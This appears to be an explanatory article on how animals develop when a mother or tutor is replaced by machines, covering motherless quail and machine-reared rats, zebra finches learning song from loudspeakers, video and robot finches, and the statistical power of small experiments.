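Chicks seem to learn the same thing from a hen. *Effect of mothering on the spatial exploratory behavior of quail chicks* reports that, in an unfamiliar place with several feeding troughs, chicks raised with a hen spread out more and reached food more easily than chicks raised without one. The proposed explanation is that a chick with a hen has to keep following her and adjusting as the scene changes.

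A hen also does things that the robots did not. She decides when to warm her chicks, and she sometimes pecks, tramples or attacks them. Her care begins as a response to the chicks. When experimenters shut a female in a small box overnight with four day-old chicks under her, the chicks' calls and pushing usually get her to mother them by morning. She also passes on some of her temperament, as chicks become more or less fearful depending on their foster mother. Pittet and colleagues point out that chicks with a highly fearful foster mother can end up more fearful than chicks with no mother.

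### Quail that had only a heater

To learn whether growing up without a hen has lasting effects, Pittet and colleagues gave 22 sets of four quail chicks to foster mothers and put another 22 sets in similar cages with a heater. They removed the hens and heaters after 11 days, the age at which young quail naturally disperse. They later ran a series of tests on 22 adult females from each group.

The largest difference was in a detour task. The birds had eaten very little for 12 hours and had to go around an obstacle to reach a feeder they could see behind it. Thirteen of the 22 mothered females succeeded, compared with 4 of the 22 motherless ones. Fear does not seem to explain the failures, since the motherless birds set off as quickly and moved as much as the others.

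The motherless birds did seem more fearful in other tests. They avoided a strange object more, crouched more often when a person stopped at the cage, and took longer to approach a stuffed quail. But the evidence is more mixed than the authors' summary of it. When a door opened onto an unfamiliar box, the motherless females put their heads out after about 6 seconds and the mothered ones after 21, which would normally suggest that the motherless birds were bolder. The two groups behaved alike when there were live quail at the end of a tunnel. The researchers also compared many behaviours one at a time, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

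The researchers then gave each female four unrelated chicks to care for. The motherless females warmed them for as long as the mothered ones did, sat in the same postures and reacted the same way when the chicks were taken from them. But on the third day they attacked their chicks more than five times as often, and they paced more and were more active. These differences had largely faded by the second half of the care period. Being raised by a mother did not prevent serious failures, since the researchers excluded four mothered and two motherless females for injuring chicks or failing to warm them.

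The harm was much milder than what Harlow saw in his motherless monkeys. Pittet and colleagues suggest that growing up with siblings may have limited it, and that maternal care in precocial species such as quail may depend less on early experience.

The effects still reached the next generation. Chicks whose foster mother had grown up without a mother took about 22 seconds to leave a shelter, compared with 8 seconds for the others. They also kept further from unfamiliar quail and gave distress calls sooner. They cannot have inherited this behaviour from the females that raised them, because they were not related. The two groups did equally well on the detour task, with about three-quarters of each succeeding. Pittet and colleagues suspect that the cages were too small for differences in mothering to affect spatial skills. Another possibility is that having a hen to follow, even a nervous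 one, is enough for chicks to develop those skills.

### Rat pups fed by a pump

Rat pups need more than food to grow. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* recounts that in the 1970s Cynthia Kuhn and Saul Schanberg, at Duke University, separated pups from their mothers and fed them, but the pups did not grow. Their growth hormone was low, although their stress hormone was normal. Artificial rearing has improved, but it remains difficult. *Early-life maternal care is required for the typical development of calming responses* reports that pups of one mouse strain and its hybrids kept dying in their first week, so the researchers had to switch to another strain.

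In the usual method for rats, each pup lives alone in a cup while a pump delivers milk through a tube. In *Physiological changes of growth hormone during lactation in pup rats artificially reared*, experimenters also stroked each pup's back with a paintbrush for 45 seconds, five times a day, gave it wood chips that smelled of a mother's cage, and kept it in a room where it could hear other litters. Brushing prevents some of the damage to a nerve in the leg, though it does not reproduce a mother's licking.

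Alison Fleming and her colleagues used this method to study how such pups develop. In *Intergenerational effects of complete maternal deprivation and replacement stimulation on maternal behavior*, Gonzalez, Lovic and colleagues (2001) raised some female pups from each litter by machine from day 4 to day 20 and had mothers raise the others. The machine-reared pups got either very little stroking or much more. When they later had litters of their own, they retrieved, licked and crouched over their pups less than mother-reared females did, and spent more time digging, climbing and chasing their own tails. Their daughters, which they raised themselves, later mothered in a similar way.

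These problems start early. Gonzalez and Fleming (2002), in *Artificial Rearing Causes Changes in Maternal Behavior*, put 20-day-old females with younger pups. The machine-reared juveniles licked the pups less and showed less activity in a brain area important for maternal behaviour. The reduction was greatest in those that had received little stroking.

Machine rearing also impairs rats' attention and self-control. *Impulsive rats are less maternal* (Lovic, Palombo and Fleming, 2011) describes earlier work in which machine-reared rats paid attention less well than their mother-reared siblings. In the paper's new experiment, rats had to wait 20 seconds before responding to earn a reward, and machine-reared females found this harder. The more impulsive a female was, the less she licked her pups. Impulsiveness may make a rat a worse mother, though a correlation can't establish that.

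### How much stroking repaired

In the 2001 experiment, the maternal behaviour of the heavily stroked females fell between that of the other machine-reared females and that of the mother-reared ones, and did not differ significantly from either. Extra stroking probably helped, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest benefit to a nearly complete one. They therefore support a weaker claim than that of Lovic and colleagues, who say that extra stroking can reverse the loss of maternal behaviour.

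*Complete maternal deprivation affects social, but not spatial, learning in adult rats* (Lévy, Melo and colleagues, 2003) found that female rats raised by a machine with regular stroking learned spatial tasks as well as mother-reared rats but did worse at social learning. They failed to distinguish a young rat they had already met from a new one. Two weeks after experience with pups, they were slower than mother-reared rats to respond maternally to pups again. They also did not learn to prefer a food that a familiar rat had eaten, which is a common way for rats to learn from each other what is safe to eat.

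Other pups may provide something that stroking with a brush can't. Melo, Lovic and colleagues (2006), in *Maternal and littermate deprivation disrupts maternal behavior and social‐learning of food preference*, found that stroking, nest odour and growing up with other pups prevented the deficits in both maternal behaviour and learning about food. The pups in the earlier experiments had lost their siblings as well as their mother, so some of the harm attributed to losing the mother probably came from isolation, as it did in Harlow's monkeys.

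Company after weaning seems to come too late to prevent some of these effects. *Behavioural Responses of Artificially Reared Rats to Reward and Novelty* (Lomanowska, 2005) compared 39 machine-reared males with 43 raised by a foster mother. From day 21, half of each group lived alone and half lived with other rats. The machine-reared males were more active, had a stronger preference for sugar and, as adults, responded more strongly to morphine. Living with other rats made no significant difference to any of these results.

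Touch may also have to begin by a certain age to calm pups. *The oxytocin system and early‐life experience‐dependent plastic changes* notes that brushing isolated rat and mandarin vole pups lowers their distress at separation. But stroking did not calm mouse pups that had grown up without licking. A gene involved in signalling between neurons was about half as active as normal in their hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control sleep and stress. Reducing the gene's activity in mother-reared pups also stopped stroking from calming them. Other responses to touch, such as going limp when carried, developed normally without a mother.

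### Heat, movement and touch compared

| What the machine supplied | What was normal or improved | What remained impaired or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, for quail with siblings | Survival, warming of their own chicks | Detours, reactions to strange objects, early gentleness with chicks |
| Heat and movement, for quail with siblings | Faster detours at two weeks | Fearfulness and later mothering untested |
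| Milk and warmth, for rats alone | Survival | Maternal care, attention, self-control |
| Milk, warmth and stroking, for rats alone | Spatial learning, part of maternal care | Learning from and about other rats |

Each replacement mainly improved behaviour closely related to the experience it provided. Movement helped quail get around an obstacle, much as Mason's moving surrogate kept infant monkeys from rocking. Stroking female rat pups partly restored the licking and crouching they later used to care for their own young. The effect of growing up without a mother on spatial skill depended on the species. Motherless quail were bad at detours, while motherless rats learned spatial tasks normally. Quail chicks spend their first days walking after their mother, whereas newborn rats stay in the nest.

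None of these machines responded to the animal's behaviour. The quail robots moved on a preset programme, and brushing followed the experimenter's schedule whether or not the pup was distressed. Some of the remaining deficits may therefore have arisen because the care did not depend on what the animal did.

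## Why do some songbirds learn poorly from a loudspeaker?

Young songbirds learn to sing by copying an adult's song. A loudspeaker can play that song accurately to a bird of any age, as often as the experimenter likes. Some species learn well this way. Others learn poorly from a loudspeaker but well from a live adult, including the zebra finch, a small Australian bird whose song learning has been studied more closely than any other species'. Researchers still disagree about what the loudspeaker lacks.

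### How a zebra finch learns its song

Only male zebra finches sing. Each male repeats a motif, a fixed string of distinct sounds called syllables. A young male begins by memorising an adult's motif. *Multimodal cues in songbird vocal learning provide perspective on discrepancies* (Varkevisser, Simon and colleagues, 2022) puts the sensitive period for this at roughly 20 to 65 days after hatching. He usually learns from the male that rears him. If that male is a Bengalese finch, he learns its song even when adults of his own species live alongside him.

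A young male starts to practise a song before he has finished memorising it. Tchernichovski, Mitra and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamics of the Vocal Imitation Process*, followed this practice over seven weeks. Soon after hearing a song, the young birds began repeating a few simple sounds, which the researchers called prototypes. They slowly moved from repeating one sound to singing different sounds in sequence. Successive versions of a single prototype could develop into copies of quite different syllables.

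At about 90 days the song "crystallises", or becomes fixed, and researchers have generally believed that it then stays the same for life. Canaries, however, add new material every breeding season, according to *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations*.

A bird that never hears an adult still sings, but abnormally. A zebra finch raised without a tutor produces unusually long, simple syllables, many of them noisy. Some features typical of the species can still appear, but a young bird needs a tutor to learn the particular syllables and their order.

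### Tape tutors and live tutors

In the 1950s William Thorpe raised young chaffinches in the laboratory and played recorded songs to them. Using a sound spectrograph, which turns sound into a picture, he showed that the birds had copied what they heard. Teaching birds with recordings became known as tape tutoring. It let experimenters choose which song a bird heard and when, and Peter Marler used it to train white-crowned sparrows. Researchers also played songs to birds of different ages to find out when a species could learn, and these experiments provided much of the early evidence for sensitive periods.

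In 1984, Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich cast doubt on earlier estimates of when songbirds can learn. Their white-crowned sparrows learned songs from live tutors after the age at which tapes had stopped working. A bird that ignored a loudspeaker was therefore not necessarily too old to learn, and the earlier estimates partly reflected the limits of tapes. Many biologists came to believe that social interaction with a tutor helps a bird learn, and may be essential in some species.

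Douglas Nelson objected in the late 1990s that live and tape tutors differ in much more than social contact. Most recordings repeat one performance exactly, while a live male varies his pitch, tempo and number of syllables. The pupil can usually see a live male, whose behavior may signal that he is about to sing. He also keeps the pupil company, whereas many tape-tutored birds live alone. Nelson did not dispute that live tutors often taught better, but he doubted that anyone had shown why.

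In an experiment that Lucy Eales published in 1989, eleven young zebra finches could see and interact with a tutor in the next cage, and all of them copied at least part of his song. Of seven that could only exchange sounds with a tutor behind a screen, four copied him and three sang elements they had heard before they were 35 days old. None of the eight that heard the tutor through a loudspeaker copied anything. The birds that could interact more with a tutor learned more, but interaction may not be the only reason. As Nelson pointed out, the first group lived in a room with many other zebra finches, while the other two lived in soundproof boxes.

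### Passive playback, pecking and a live male

Derégnaucourt, Poirier and colleagues, in *Comparisons of different methods to train a young zebra finch (Taeniopygia guttata)* (2013), compared three ways of teaching song to zebra finches. They removed the fathers of 62 young males ten days after hatching, isolated each young bird at 35 days old, and trained it from 43 to 100 days old. Some birds heard 20 recorded songs a day whatever they did. Others had to peck a key to hear a song, up to 20 a day, a method called operant tutoring. The rest lived with an adult male.

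| Training | Birds | Share of the tutor's song copied | Near-perfect copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive playback | 19 | About 60% | None |
| Playback triggered by pecking | 33 | About 61% | Some |
| Live adult male | 10 | About 76% | Some |

Varkevisser and colleagues read these percentages off a graph in the original paper. The percentages measure only how much a bird copied, and on that measure pecking appears not to have helped. Derégnaucourt and colleagues judged learning by a combined score that also counted how accurately a bird copied each sound and whether he kept the order. On that score, the birds that pecked did significantly better than the passive group, and the birds with live tutors did better than both. Pecking therefore seems to have improved the quality of the copies more than the amount copied. Some of the birds that pecked copied almost perfectly, but others copied poorly.

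Poor scheduling does not explain why passive playback failed. The researchers played songs just after the lights came on or just before they went off, so that the birds could predict them, but neither timing produced good copies. They also kept the number of songs low, because earlier work had shown that zebra finches learn a recording less well if they hear it too often.

*Vocal imitation in zebra finches is inversely related to model abundance* (Tchernichovski, Lints and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which young males pecked a key to hear a motif, and the researchers varied how many times a day it would play. Forty playbacks, totaling 30 seconds of sound, were enough for a fairly complete imitation, and birds that heard more copied less completely. The same effect might explain why a young male copies his father less fully when he has brothers, because each brother hears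 more versions of the song as the others begin to imitate it. So a live tutor's advantage is unlikely to come simply from singing more than a loudspeaker plays.

It is less certain that control over the recording helps. The best test is a yoked control, in which a passive bird hears the same playback that its partner triggers. In a 1993 experiment by Patrice Adret, the birds that triggered the songs copied more than their yoked partners, but each group had only three birds. Two other experiments found no difference. The passive birds in the 2013 comparison were not yoked to the pecking birds. They heard songs at set times, whether or not they were paying attention, while a bird that pecked was at least awake and interested.

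A bird that sings a poor copy may also have memorised more of the song than he sings. Young males trained with tapes later prefer the song they heard to an unfamiliar one, even if they copied it badly, which suggests that they remember it. However, another group found that an auditory area of the brain responded more strongly to the tutor's song in birds that had copied it better, so poor copiers may have stored it less well. A bird may need to remember much less to recognise a song than to reproduce it.

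Poor learners also seemed able to change their songs later. After day 100, Derégnaucourt and colleagues moved their finches into a shared aviary and later recorded many of them again. The worse a bird had copied his model, the more his song tended to change, regardless of how he had been trained. Baptista and Petrinovich's work on sparrows had also suggested that age alone does not end learning. Some of the finches may have picked up syllables from their new companions, but they may also have invented them.

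### Attention, arousal and reward

Perhaps young birds pay more attention to a live singer. *Mechanisms underlying the social enhancement of vocal learning in songbirds* (Chen, Matheson and Sakata, 2016) compared young zebra finches that met a tutor with yoked birds that only heard him. Even one day of contact improved learning. The birds that met the tutor paid more attention to his songs, which the researchers considered central to the benefit. Adult males also sing differently to young birds than to other adult males, which may help hold the young birds' attention.

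The researchers used audio links to try to separate the effect of conversation from that of the tutor's physical presence. Some young birds could exchange sounds with a tutor they could not see, while others could only listen. The two groups learned equally badly. But each had only one day of tutoring this way, so the test might have missed a benefit that takes longer to appear.

Neuroscience News reports that social tutoring also increased activity in midbrain neurons that release noradrenaline and dopamine, chemicals involved in arousal and reward. In *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour* (2018), Tanaka, Sun and colleagues recorded from one group of these neurons in young males that had never had a tutor. Eighteen of 22 neurons became more active when a live adult male sang. They did not respond to a silent male, a female or a loudspeaker,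 even when the loudspeaker played the song of a male the bird had recently met. Playing the song with a live female in the cage did not activate them either.

When these neurons fire, they release dopamine in HVC, a brain area essential for learning and producing song. Tanaka and colleagues blocked dopamine there while young males spent 90 minutes with a tutor on each of five days. The birds watched the tutor as attentively as usual but did not copy him, so attention alone was evidently not enough for learning. Blocking dopamine just after each session did not impair learning.

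The researchers also replaced the missing signal by using light to stimulate the dopamine-releasing fibres while a loudspeaker played a song. These birds copied the song significantly more than birds that had heard the loudspeaker alone. The recording therefore contained enough information for the birds to copy the song, but it did not normally trigger the release of dopamine that helps the brain store it.

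A second brain pathway also seems to be needed. Katic, Morohashi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2022), in *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning*, studied the locus coeruleus, a small region that controls arousal. Its neurons responded to recorded songs but responded more strongly to a live tutor. In six young males, the researchers silenced its connections to an auditory memory area only while the tutor was singing. Although these birds had seen and heard the tutor and shared a cage with him, they grew up to sing songs much less like his than six control birds did.

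Katic and colleagues call this process "social authentication", meaning that the brain checks that a song comes from a real tutor. The name may claim too much, because a singing male in the cage is also a moving, visible object with a smell, and the researchers acknowledge that a tutor stimulates several senses. The experiments show which brain signals a live tutor triggers and that learning depends on those signals, but not which feature of the tutor triggers them. They therefore leave open whether a better machine could do the same.

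### The sight of the singer

Birdsong is partly visible. A singing zebra finch opens and closes his beak, moves his throat and often dances, and the young birds that learn from him come to move in similar ways. Young nightingales learned recorded songs better when a strobe light flashed in time with the sound. A visual cue can therefore help a bird learn without social interaction. The timing of the cue seems to matter. Young zebra finches did not benefit when experimenters briefly showed them a stuffed adult male around the time of each song, perhaps because it did not move with the sound.

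In *Multimodality during live tutoring is relevant for vocal learning in zebra finches*, Varkevisser, Mendoza and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment to separate the effect of seeing a tutor from that of interacting with him. Each of the 15 groups had one adult male and three young males in a cage with three compartments. One pupil lived with the tutor, another could hear him through black cloth and watch him through a one-way mirror, and the third could only hear him. All three heard the same singing. In nearly every group, each pupil also had a young female for company, which removed the isolation that had confused earlier comparisons.

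People who compared the songs without knowing which bird was which judged that the pupils that had lived with the tutor sang most like him and those that had only heard him sang least like him. The pupils with a mirror came in between. This order would fit the idea that both sight and interaction help, but the differences were not statistically significant. The effect on timing was clearer. The pupils that could only hear the tutor changed their songs more between 65 days and adulthood, as if their learning had been delayed. They also sang more like their father than the other pupils did, though they had last heard him before training began.

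The hidden tutor was a live bird that could answer a pupil's calls, so this test removed less social contact than a loudspeaker in an empty box would. The small differences suggest that some of the poor learning blamed on loudspeakers came from keeping young birds alone. Zebra finches sing more when they have a companion, and an isolated bird may practise too little.

### Feedback from females

Female zebra finches don't sing, so a young male can't copy them, but they still improve his song. *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* reports that young males imitated their tutor more accurately when an adult female was present, and that their songs resembled his more when her calls coincided with their practice. In earlier work by Heather Williams, young males learned better with a companion than alone, but a deaf female, who could not hear their songs or respond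 to them, was not an adequate substitute.

In *Female Social Feedback Reveals Non-imitative Mechanisms of Vocal Learning in Zebra Finches*, Carouso-Peck and Goldstein (2019) tested whether the timing of a female's response matters, as Goldstein had earlier done with the mothers of babbling infants. They slowed down video of female finches and found movements too quick for people to notice, including small wing gestures and "fluff-ups", in which the female briefly raises her feathers.

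In one experiment, researchers took nine pairs of songbird brothers from their parents at 35 days and put each bird in his own soundproof chamber. One brother in each pair saw a video of a female fluffing up in response to his immature song. The other saw the fluff-ups at times unrelated to his singing. The brothers who saw timely responses copied more of the tutor's song. Since both brothers saw a female, company and visual stimulation cannot easily explain the difference. Because she appeared only on video, the result suggests that a machine can provide this part of a companion's help if it responds at the right moment.

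In *Imperceptible movements guide juvenile zebra finch song development* (2019), Carouso-Peck describes the female as guiding the young male "toward her favorite version" of the song. Female cowbirds similarly reinforce particular elements of a male's song with wing movements. This may help explain why the young cowbirds that lived with females but no adult males developed such attractive songs.

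It is less clear whether adult males teach in this way. In 1998 Bart Houx and Carel ten Cate looked for anything that zebra finch tutors did more often than chance in the 15 seconds after a pupil sang, and found nothing. In a later study, sons whose fathers more often sang in reply to them copied more accurately, but this was only a correlation. Females' feedback probably acts at a later stage than the dopamine signal. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiments, destroying the dopamine-releasing fibres in HVC at 30 days prevented copying, but destroying them at 45 days, once a bird had heard enough of his tutor, did not. A female that responds to practice helps a young male use a song he has already largely memorised. A loudspeaker in an otherwise empty chamber provides neither kind of help.

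Contingent feedback can also come from a computer. Adult songbirds will alter part of their song to avoid a burst of white noise that a computer plays whenever they sing that part a certain way. *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong* cites evidence that the company of other birds has no effect on this kind of learning or even impairs it. But these adults were adjusting a song they already had, which is easier than learning one.

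### Birds that learn well from recordings

Zebra finches are a poor guide to songbirds in general. Derégnaucourt and colleagues list eight species that learn readily from a loudspeaker, including canaries, chaffinches, nightingales and song sparrows. The list also includes white-crowned sparrows, although Baptista and Petrinovich used them to show how effective live tutors are. Treecreepers and bullfinches, however, learn almost nothing from tapes.

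The way a species uses its song may explain some of this variation. A young bird that normally learns from neighbours it hears but seldom meets has good reason to copy a song even when it can't see the singer. Zebra finches live in large groups and don't use song to defend territory. Their songs may partly signal group membership, in which case a young male should copy the birds he lives among. Starlings also live in groups and learn better from live tutors, which fits the idea, but nobody has tested it properly in zebra finches.

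The best evidence that songbirds can learn from loudspeakers comes from the wild. Mennill, Doucet and colleagues (2018), in *Wild Birds Learn Songs from Experimental Vocal Tutors*, set up 40 loudspeakers on Kent Island, off eastern Canada, where Savannah sparrows return each year to breed. The speakers played sparrow songs containing phrases that nobody had recorded there in three decades. Across five yearly cohorts, 30 birds learned songs from the speakers. Four more learned these phrases from those birds after the speakers had stopped playing them.

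Timing mattered in the wild too. For the last three cohorts, the researchers played some songs only in a bird's first summer, some only in the following spring and some in both seasons. Of the 21 birds that learned from the speakers, 19 sang songs played in both seasons and two sang songs played only in summer. None sang a song first heard in spring. A sparrow apparently memorises songs in its first months and keeps one that it hears again when it returns to breed.

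All of the birds that learned from speakers defended territories, and all but one attracted a mate. Mennill and colleagues conclude that young birds in the wild can learn without interacting with a tutor, which they found surprising given the laboratory results.

Live tutors still seem to have been more effective. The speakers often played more songs than real males sang, and if the sparrows had copied songs in proportion to how often they heard them, over half would have learned from a speaker. Of 54 males that the researchers had marked as nestlings, only 18 sang the new songs. Four birds tried out a speaker's song in their first spring and then replaced it with a local one. The sparrows also had parents, rivals and potential mates, any of which might have affected which songs they kept. The experiment shows that a sparrow with a normal social life can copy a machine, but it didn't test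 how well one would learn with only the machine.

### What "social interaction is necessary" can mean

Many songbird species copy songs from recordings. Zebra finches can learn from a loudspeaker too, and even passive playback taught some of them part of a song. But there is good evidence that a young zebra finch rarely makes an accurate copy from passive playback and often makes one from a live male. Interaction could help through the tutor's presence, his visible movements, his replies or the responses of other birds, and few experiments have varied these one at a time.

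A young bird does not have to interact with a tutor itself to learn from it. Song sparrows can learn more songs from an adult they overhear singing with another bird than from one that sings with them. Social life affects whom a bird copies as well as how accurately. According to Neuroscience News' *Amygdala Shapes Social Choices in Song-Learning Young Birds*, zebra finches with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and social behaviour, could still imitate song but chose their tutors less predictably.

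Young starlings learned from a loudspeaker when they lived alone but learned little from it when they lived with another starling. The companion presumably drew their attention away from the loudspeaker.

Conservationists met the same difficulty when they tried to teach the regent honeyeater, a critically endangered Australian songbird, its wild song. Zoos had raised young males together without wild adults, and the birds had developed an abnormal song. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) reports that recordings alone failed to teach the wild song to either large or small groups. A live tutor also failed in a large group, where the practising youngsters overwhelmed him and sang a great deal to each other. He had also arrived late, after the oldest birds had gone two and a half months without a tutor. Birds in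 small groups with live tutors did learn the song, with or without recordings, and could then teach others. After three years, 32 males, or 42 percent of those in the zoo population, sang the wild song.

The zoos were running a breeding programme and could not control everything, so group size, timing and the number of tutors per pupil changed together. Even so, putting a live adult in the aviary was not enough to teach the young birds. They probably needed to spend time close to him, which they could do only in a small group.

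## Can a robot bird teach a song as well as a live one?

Unlike a live finch, a loudspeaker has no moving beak, offers no company, and plays songs regardless of what the young bird is doing. With a robot, experimenters can add these missing features one at a time, because they control when it moves, what it sings and whether it responds. Robot finches have held young birds' interest well, but it is less clear how much they improve song learning.

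### A tutor on a screen

Video is a simpler way to show a young bird its tutor, but ordinary screens are designed for human eyes. Zebra finches have four types of colour receptor, one more than people, and they can see flicker in video that looks smooth to us. For an experiment published in 2021, researchers at Leiden University filmed singing males at 120 frames a second and adjusted the colours of the beak, cheeks and flanks to suit a finch's eye. They housed each of 44 young males with a young female and played them songs when the birds were 35 to 65 days old. Some pairs only heard the songs. Others also saw either the male singing them or a scrambled version of the video, with similar colours and movement but no recognisable bird.

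The young finches liked the realistic video best, spending more time beside it and flying up to the screen more often. But the birds that watched it did not copy the song better than the other groups on any of three measures of similarity. Human judges who did not know how each bird had been trained even rated the males that had only heard the song as better copiers than those that had watched the realistic video. The researchers suspected that the video might have distracted the birds, since the male and female sometimes competed for the perch nearest the screen.

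Video did help young males in Carouso-Peck and Goldstein's experiment, but it showed a female responding to their practice rather than a tutor singing. The flatness of the screen may also have mattered. In the doctoral thesis *Seeing voices*, Varkevisser (2022) gives this as one reason for turning to a three-dimensional robot.

### A beak that moves with the song

In *RoboFinch*, Simon, Varkevisser and colleagues (2023) describe a painted plastic finch that they printed from a scan of a stuffed male. They filmed six singing males, tracked the tips of their beaks frame by frame, and used the results to drive small electromagnetic coils taken from toy birds, so the robot could open its beak at the same moments as the male whose song was playing from a loudspeaker behind it. The robot stood just outside the cage, beside a mesh window, and did not react to the pupil.

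The researchers trained 45 young males with recorded songs for three hours a day over 30 days. All of them heard the same number of songs on the same schedule.

| Group | Males | Companion | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 12 | None | None |
| Sound and company | 9 | Young female | None |
| Robot in step | 12 | None | Moved its beak and head with the song |
| Robot out of step | 12 | None | Made the same movements in silence after each session |

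The out-of-step robot is a useful control because its pupils saw the same plastic bird make the same movements. Any advantage for the in-step group should therefore come from seeing the movement and hearing the sound at the same time.

The combination attracted the birds. In the first week, males with the in-step robot spent 27 percent of their time on the perch closest to it, compared with 5 percent for males with the out-of-step robot. They also practised their own songs less while the tutor's song was playing, as if they had stopped to listen. They practised more in the second half of the training than in the first. But males with a female companion and no robot also sang less during the tutor's songs.

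Varkevisser's thesis compares how well 44 of these males copied the songs and reports no significant difference between the groups on any of its three measures of similarity. The judges scored the out-of-step group highest on how much of the tutor's song it had copied, and the in-step group highest on how much of its own song came from the tutor. Copying was modest overall. When the scores are converted back from the thesis's statistical scale, the birds earned roughly 28 percent of the maximum for resemblance to their tutor, and 15 percent for resemblance to a male they had never heard.

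The robot's beak movements kept their timing but became less precise during the experiment, so the beak sometimes failed to open or close for a particular sound. A better robot might teach more. In this experiment, the moving beak made little measurable difference to what the birds learned, although it clearly changed how they behaved.

### A robot that answers

MANDABOT, a robot finch built for researchers at the University of Paris Nanterre, stands inside the cage with a perch on either side. Each perch sits on a sensor that registers weight. When the pupil lands on one, the robot turns towards the bird and either moves its head or sings one of 20 songs recorded from a single adult male. When the bird leaves, the robot turns back to face the front.

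A second system answers calls. When a microphone picks up a sound above a set loudness, a computer records 180 milliseconds of it, about the length of the longest contact calls. A small neural network takes another 100 milliseconds to classify the sound as a bird call or cage noise. If it is a bird call, the robot plays one of 50 recorded contact calls in reply. The whole process takes a little over a quarter of a second. In a preliminary test, the network recognised about 97 percent of bird calls correctly.

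In the robot's first song-learning experiment, published in 2022, twelve young males trained with live tutors and twelve with MANDABOT. Each bird spent an hour a day with its tutor, five days a week for five weeks. Each bird taught by the robot heard songs recorded from one of the live tutors, so both groups had the same songs to copy.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they copied the songs (P = 0.62). If both kinds of tutor worked equally well, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 62 of every 100 such experiments.

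The young finches treated the robot a little like another bird. In the first half-hour that they could touch it, nine of the twelve pecked it and four sat pressed against it, as finches do with companions. One of the four stayed there for nearly three-quarters of the session. Over the whole experiment, the robot answered an average of about 18,600 calls per bird, or roughly one every five seconds. But birds that received more replies did not copy the song any better.

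The pupils triggered the songs with their landings, so they largely determined how many they heard, which averaged about 250 over the five weeks. In both groups, copying improved with the number of songs heard up to a point and then got worse, and the robot's pupils reached that peak sooner. The two poorest copiers had heard only 7 and 26 songs. They may have learned little because they heard so few, or they may have been less interested in the robot, and so both landed beside it less and paid less attention when it sang.

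Simon and colleagues point out that a live male starts singing when he likes, and the young bird may then approach to listen, whereas MANDABOT sings because the young bird has approached. The young bird therefore gets a response that a real tutor might not give, and is in a good position to hear the song.

The 2022 scores were higher than those in earlier experiments with loudspeakers or video. It is unclear whether the robot's replies were the reason, because the experiment had no group that heard a loudspeaker on the same schedule. Comparing MANDABOT with RoboFinch doesn't isolate the effect of the replies either. RoboFinch's pupils heard 69 songs a day, or about 2,070 in all, roughly eight times as many as the average MANDABOT pupil, and they could not touch their robot. Either difference might affect learning.

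### Replaying the robot to another bird

*Influence of behavioural contingency on developmental song learning in young zebra finches* (Araguas, Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the replies mattered. Twelve young males had a MANDABOT that responded to them, and another twelve had one that did not. The training again lasted an hour a day for 25 days.

The researchers made the responsive robot sing less readily than before. Each time the pupil landed on the perch, the robot gave one of 110 programmed responses, chosen at random, only ten of which included a song. The robot always turned towards the pupil but seldom sang, and the pupil had to leave the perch and return to trigger another response. This reduced the risk that an enthusiastic pupil would hear too many songs. On the first day, when a grid separated the two, the robot sang ten times regardless of what the pupil did, so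 that every pupil heard some song.

A computer logged everything the responsive robot did in each session. The researchers then replayed those logs, day by day, to the other twelve birds, each a yoked control for one bird in the responsive group.

Suppose a bird in the responsive group calls three minutes into a session, and his robot calls back. Two minutes later he lands beside the robot, and it turns to him and sings. His yoked partner's robot also calls at three minutes, though the partner may have been silent or eating. At five minutes that robot turns towards a perch that may be empty and sings the same song. The two robots make the same sounds and movements at the same times, but only the first robot's depend on what its pupil does.

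In a simpler comparison between a responsive robot and a motionless one, the responsive robot's pupils could have learned more because of its movement or the number of songs it sang, rather than its responsiveness. The number matters because hearing too few or too many songs can impair copying. The yoked design gives both birds in a pair the same number.

A yoked control matches the robot's behavior but not everything the pupil experiences. After the first two days, a bird with the responsive robot was nearly always close by when the robot began to sing, because his landing had triggered the song. The yoked bird could be anywhere in the cage. Even a clear advantage for the responsive robot would not show whether the birds learned because the robot responded to them or because they heard and saw the song better from nearby.

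The yoked birds probably also received some replies by accident. If the robot called about as often as in 2022, and at random times, a robot call would have followed nearly one in five of a yoked bird's calls within a second. Real calls tend to come in bursts, so the actual figure could be quite different. These accidental replies would have made the two conditions more alike than intended.

The birds with the responsive robot copied the song slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did, however, spend more time near the robot and interact with it more often. *Zebra finch females flexibly communicate with each other and with AI-driven acoustic* (2026) reports a similar effect on engagement in adult females. Some aspects of their vocal exchanges weakened when they heard recordings that did not respond to them. The researchers then built a generative audio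 model that could exchange calls with finches in real time. This study examined vocal exchanges, not song learning.

The 2026 MANDABOT result makes it harder to attribute the robot's 2022 success to its replies. A robot that replayed another bird's session seems to have taught almost as well as one that responded. The robot's body, its movement, the company it provided or the limited number of songs may have mattered more. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect of replying, so it does not rule out a useful one.

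### What twelve birds per group can detect

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it will find a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Power depends on the number of animals and on how large the difference is compared with the ordinary variation between animals, which statisticians measure in standard deviations.

For two groups of *n* birds each, with the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the smallest difference that gives 80 percent power is approximately

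(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80 percent power. With twelve birds per group, the formula gives 1.14, or about 1.2 after allowing for the extra uncertainty of small samples.

If live tutors were better than robots by 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large difference, a randomly chosen pupil of a live tutor would copy better than a randomly chosen pupil of a robot about 80 percent of the time. A difference of half a standard deviation would still matter to anyone choosing a tutor, but an experiment with twelve birds per group would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 64 birds per group.

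In the 2013 comparison of training methods, the gap between birds with live tutors and birds that pecked for recordings was about 15 percentage points. If individual birds' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with twelve birds per group would reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more, and could easily miss one as large as the gap in 2013.

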